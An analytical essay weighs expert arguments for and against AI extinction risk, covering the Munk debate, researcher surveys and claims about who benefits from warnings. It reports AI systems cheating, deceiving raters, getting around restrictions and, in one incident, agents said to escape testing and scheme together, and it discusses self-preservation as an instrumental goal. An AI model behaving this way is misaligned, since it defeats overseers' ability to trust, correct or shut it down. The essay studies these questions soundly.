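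Bengio grants that people cannot easily swap out a goal like compassion, but he replies that some people ignore it, most of us readily adopt an employer's goals, and AI researchers change the goals of learning machines all the time. He also points out that a machine doesn't have to be fully general to be a threat, which is the more serious problem for Mitchell. Today's models can prove famous theorems while showing poor judgement about which experiments to run, so machines can have some abilities without others that accompany them in people. Even if Mitchell is right about general intelligence, her argument doesn't rule out harm from a system that is brilliant at hacking and persuasion and mediocre at everything else.

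She was partly right, because current chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing and rarely misread a request as crudely as Russell's climate machine does. A current model interprets a request for a plan to cut carbon dioxide as a request for one that leaves people alive. But no one has yet shown that this understanding will reliably govern what much more capable systems do. Conitzer also argues, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey.

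### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on 22 June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

A viewer commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalled Mitchell arguing that the danger was unlikely and that talk of it was "ungrounded speculation", since earlier fears about AI had been overblown. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, which is the subject of her 2019 essay.

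The same post reports that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33 percent opposed it. Only 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end, some of them persuaded that AI was not a threat (Munk Debates, 2023). If all 3 percent moved that way, the final vote was about 64 to 36. Mitchell and LeCun therefore changed slightly more minds than their opponents, but most of the audience still disagreed with them.

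### Domingos, Etzioni and who sets the goals

Domingos and Etzioni start from the fact that engineers build AI. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but computers did not evolve, so Domingos thinks they have no will of their own and only work out how to reach the goals people set. Etzioni adds that intelligence is different from autonomy, since a program can play chess better than any person without ever deciding to start a game.

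LeCun has argued similarly that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that any objective people build in will make self-preservation an instrumental goal, because a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective. The people setting the goals may also be malicious. Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, a program that someone jokingly told to destroy humanity, and asks what would happen if a much more capable system were given the same instruction.

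Bengio largely accepts Etzioni's distinction. He is confident that people could build a superhuman AI that had no goals and only answered questions, and that it would be useful and safe. But someone could easily write a program that prompts such a system for ways to achieve a goal and then carries them out. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT. Companies now sell agents that work unsupervised for hours, because customers want the work done, not just advice on how to do it.

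Schmidhuber disagrees with Domingos more directly than Bengio does. In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber said that for decades his laboratory had had AIs that set their own goals, much as babies invent their own experiments. He thinks AIs without this freedom will never become as clever as those with it. If he is right, anyone competing to build the cleverest machine has a reason to let it set its own goals.

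The claim that goals come from people is also ambiguous. Developers choose what to reward in training, but a system may learn to pursue something else that earns the same reward. Bengio gives the example of a language model whose trainers reward the answers that human raters prefer. The model may learn to please the raters, although its trainers wanted it to tell the truth.

A reward can also look like a good measure of what people care about until an AI starts to optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Bengio expects even a slight mismatch between what people intend and what they reward to matter more as the AI becomes more powerful. He compares this to powerful corporations being better than small ones at finding loopholes in the law.

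Recent AI systems have cheated on tasks, deceived people and got around restrictions when nobody intended them to. Mitchell thinks training data can explain the stories of chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. She may well be right, and that is a good reason not to assume that the machine has a secret will. But a model that picked up a bad habit from its training data still has an aim that its developers did not choose.

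This evidence suggests that developers can influence what a model pursues but can't choose it the way a passenger chooses a taxi's destination. Domingos's claim that there is zero chance of a takeover requires control closer to the passenger's. The evidence doesn't show that current models seek power as an instrumental goal.

### Whether sceptical experts know these arguments

People who warn about AI extinction sometimes suspect that other AI researchers reject the argument because they have never encountered it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied (about 10 percent), two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

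Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal leads to the same instrumental goals. Another 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which understates the experts' familiarity.) Of those who knew the idea, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of those who did not.

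| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

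Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which means that one explains about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. Many respondents who did not know the term also evidently accepted the idea, because half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

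Field also tested the suspicion more directly with an experiment. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an excerpt from Russell on alignment and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were not statistically significant. One short passage can teach only so much, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. But ignorance cannot fully explain scepticism, and it does not explain Mitchell's, since her essay sets out Russell's and Bostrom's argument before rejecting it.

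## Do public extinction warnings do more harm than good?

How likely extinction is and whether anyone should publicise the risk are separate questions. Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he complained that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still welcome the headlines because they bring money to safety research.

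### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Mitchell's main complaint is that a speculative danger draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Domingos similarly wrote in *The Master Algorithm* that people fear computers will get too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which Nature's editors told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

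The complaint returned after Coxon's resignation. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that September. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) named job losses and environmental damage from data centres among the harms people were overlooking.

All this assumes that people who worry more about extinction worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Some read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its benefits,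 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten these texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter, although only the third and largest experiment used all three measures.

Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought were much more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

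One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and in the first experiment the same headlines had made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least after reading the headlines once.

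The experiments are weak evidence about legislators or funders. A participant can rate every danger higher, but a legislature has limited time, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, regulators' attention and which experts regulators consult. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

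To settle whether extinction warnings draw attention away from issues such as jobs and data centres, somebody would have to compare bills, hearings and grants before and after a burst of warnings. Hiltzik describes politicians rushing to propose laws reining in AI research in autumn 2026, but gives no example of a bill on either issue that they dropped to do so.

Some measures would address both kinds of danger. Mitchell responded to the Hugging Face break-in with an essay that autumn, which Hiltzik quotes. She objected to the picture of rogue agents escaping their cages and scheming together, and wrote that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Someone who fears extinction would want safe testing conditions too. The security specialists in Hall's article likewise thought the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

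No response by Schmidhuber or Etzioni to the September warnings seems to have been widely reported, but that doesn't show whether either has changed his mind.

### Whether the warnings exaggerate what experts believe

In early 2023, people warning about AI often repeated that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Mitchell checked the claim in a blog post that year and was not convinced. The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Of the researchers invited, 738 (17 percent) replied. Only 162 of them answered the question behind the claim, so "half" meant about 80 people.

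Having only 162 answers is less of a problem than it looks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group assigns questions at random to keep the survey short, so the other respondents had not skipped this one. A random sample of 162 is usually accurate to within about eight percentage points. But the median was sensitive to small changes because so many people answer either 5 or 10 percent, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledged that the median lay close to the divide between those two answers. The low response rate is a bigger problem, since random assignment cannot correct for who chose to reply.

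AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with a much larger sample, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. Respondents estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). Each also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

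| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

So "half of AI researchers" is about right for one wording of the question and too high for another. It is wrong to say that half of them see a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, because the questions also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. None of the questions was about the next ten years. The survey therefore does not directly support Hubinger's estimate or Coxon's date, and its combined forecast put the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence being feasible at 2047.

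Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, partly because respondents had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence would be built. The question about its long-run effects does include that assumption, but the questions specifically about extinction are about future AI in general, and respondents gave somewhat higher estimates on those.

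Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who is not Melanie Mitchell, criticised the survey for leaving out AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, though Grace and colleagues found seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

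Others objected that the survey's funders included Open Philanthropy, which supports work on existential risk, so people already worried about AI might have shaped the questions or been keener to answer them. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that it paid respondents to attract people with no special interest. Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

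People who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. This is a good response to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also makes the result less authoritative, because the shared answer probably doesn't come from careful analysis. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any.

Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are not reliable forecasters. They cite a study in which the public's estimates of the danger differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. In the same study, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey also expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but three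 years later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

The survey is still evidence against the claim, made in the headline of Etzioni's 2016 article, that AI researchers are not worried. It also gives Mitchell some support, since 55 percent of the respondents who were asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Even so, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

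Lists of signatories can mislead in the same way as percentages. When he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, Schneier read it as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered "a really low bar". After the headlines appeared, he wrote that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. He also agreed with three other researchers who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. The organisers did not hide the word, since the statement is one sentence long. But his case shows that a signature is not always evidence that the signatory expects, or even fears, extinction.

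### Whether the remedies would work

Schmidhuber responded to the pause letter in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race* without discussing whether AI was dangerous. He objected that the letter kept referring to "we", as if humanity had a common will. He wrote that ten people will give ten different opinions of what is good, some of them incompatible. He argued that governments disagree too, and that no great power will stop because each suspects that another will continue, perhaps secretly, and gain an advantage. He added that a moratorium would only hurt Switzerland, which at the time published more papers per head at major AI conferences than any other country.

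He was right that the companies would ignore the letter, and governments have since given him more evidence. According to Sinha, President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

But rivals can sometimes agree without sharing any idea of what is good. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, at the height of the Cold War, because each preferred that neither side conduct them. Such tests are easy to detect from abroad. Schmidhuber's point about secrecy is stronger, because a moratorium on AI would require each country to be able to check what the others are training.

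Even if a pause is impossible, the warning may be true, as Hinton believes. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact isn't wrong just because there is no rocket to deflect it. If there is a danger, the race Schmidhuber describes makes it harder to avoid, and Coxon described the same pressure inside the companies.

In interviews in 2023, Schmidhuber gave reasons to think the danger itself was modest. He told the Guardian that most AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier, and that people can fight bad actors with the same tools those actors use. Elsewhere he traced this pattern from sticks and rocks through gunpowder to drones, with each side learning to use the other's technology. He thought an AI arms race was a far smaller existential threat than nuclear warheads.

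The aims of most AI research don't settle how dangerous the rest is. Most biology is harmless or beneficial too, but one engineered virus could kill a great many people before anyone made a vaccine. The history of weapons isn't very comforting either, since some peoples faced gunpowder before they had any of their own. Schmidhuber also assumes that people on both sides control their tools, whereas the warnings are partly about AI that nobody controls. He may be right that nuclear weapons are worse today, but the May 2023 statement called for AI risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war, not ahead of it.

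Domingos dismissed the pause letter as an early April Fools' joke, but the remark contains no argument. Objections to a moratorium apply only to warnings that ask for one. The May 2023 statement proposed no policy, and Forlini criticised Coxon for failing to explain what people were supposed to do.

Many researchers treat the danger of AI and what to do about it as separate questions. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 39 percent chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. Only 5 percent chose much slower progress.

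### Who gains from the warnings

Etzioni told the New York Times in June 2023 that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk, but he gave no reason in that remark. In October 2026, Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who spent much of his career at Berkeley, gave several reasons for dismissing such talk, many of them about the motives of the people issuing warnings.

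In an interview with the French newspaper Libération, published in English as *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He did not object to people discussing it as science fiction, but thought it "very, very harmful" as the dominant way of talking about AI. He described young employees who resign in public as naive people who want to feel virtuous and important and already have their share options. He said companies want attention and an excuse. Once they are listed on the stock market, they can tell shareholders that they missed a target because they were saving humanity. He dismissed their calls for regulation as theatre by firms that want to control how governments regulate them.

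Anthropic's timing made such suspicions easy to believe. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some critics called the post "fear marketing" and others called it a disastrous gaffe. Either is possible, because a warning that the company's product could kill people might attract investors' attention or drive them away. Hiltzik reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus also mentioned "existential risks to humanity". But companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of either marketing or sincere fear.

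In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. But he also mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company, so the industry may have helped spread the story but did not invent it. Ball is more persuasive when he complains that journalists assume the people making a technology know best what it will do. As the 2023 survey suggests, building language models does not make someone good at forecasting humanity's future.

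Jordan's description of the people who resign also fits Coxon badly. Jordan said many of them do no engineering and come from the humanities, but Coxon worked on pretraining and, as Marcus points out, had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but still objected to false claims people were spreading about Coxon's career.

The sceptics have interests too. When Schmidhuber wrote that a moratorium would damage Switzerland, he was chief scientist at NNAISENSE, a Lugano company that hoped to build the first practical general-purpose AI, and his article mentioned the company and its motto. Brooks and Etzioni have both founded technology companies. Mitchell and Domingos have written popular books about AI, and a writer known for a position has a professional reason to keep it. Jordan holds a research chair in "markets and learning" and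 wants people to treat AI as an economic phenomenon. If such interests were enough to discredit an argument, hardly anyone who knows the field could take part in the debate.

Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word. Jordan gave a separate reason for rejecting Hinton's case. He summarised it as three claims: that we know how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and can then pool what millions of copies learn. He finds none of them credible, and a reader can examine each one without knowing who pays either man. Hubinger published no calculation for his figure of more than 10 percent, so readers have only his judgement to go on. It is reasonable to ask whether his job might affect that judgement, although working at Anthropic could as easily make someone play down the danger as exaggerate it.

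Coxon's claim that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone is also testimony. Marcus thinks Coxon was in a position to know which views were common, though not universal, at the two companies, and several of Coxon's former colleagues confirmed his claim. His share options are not evidence about whether the people who hold this belief are right.
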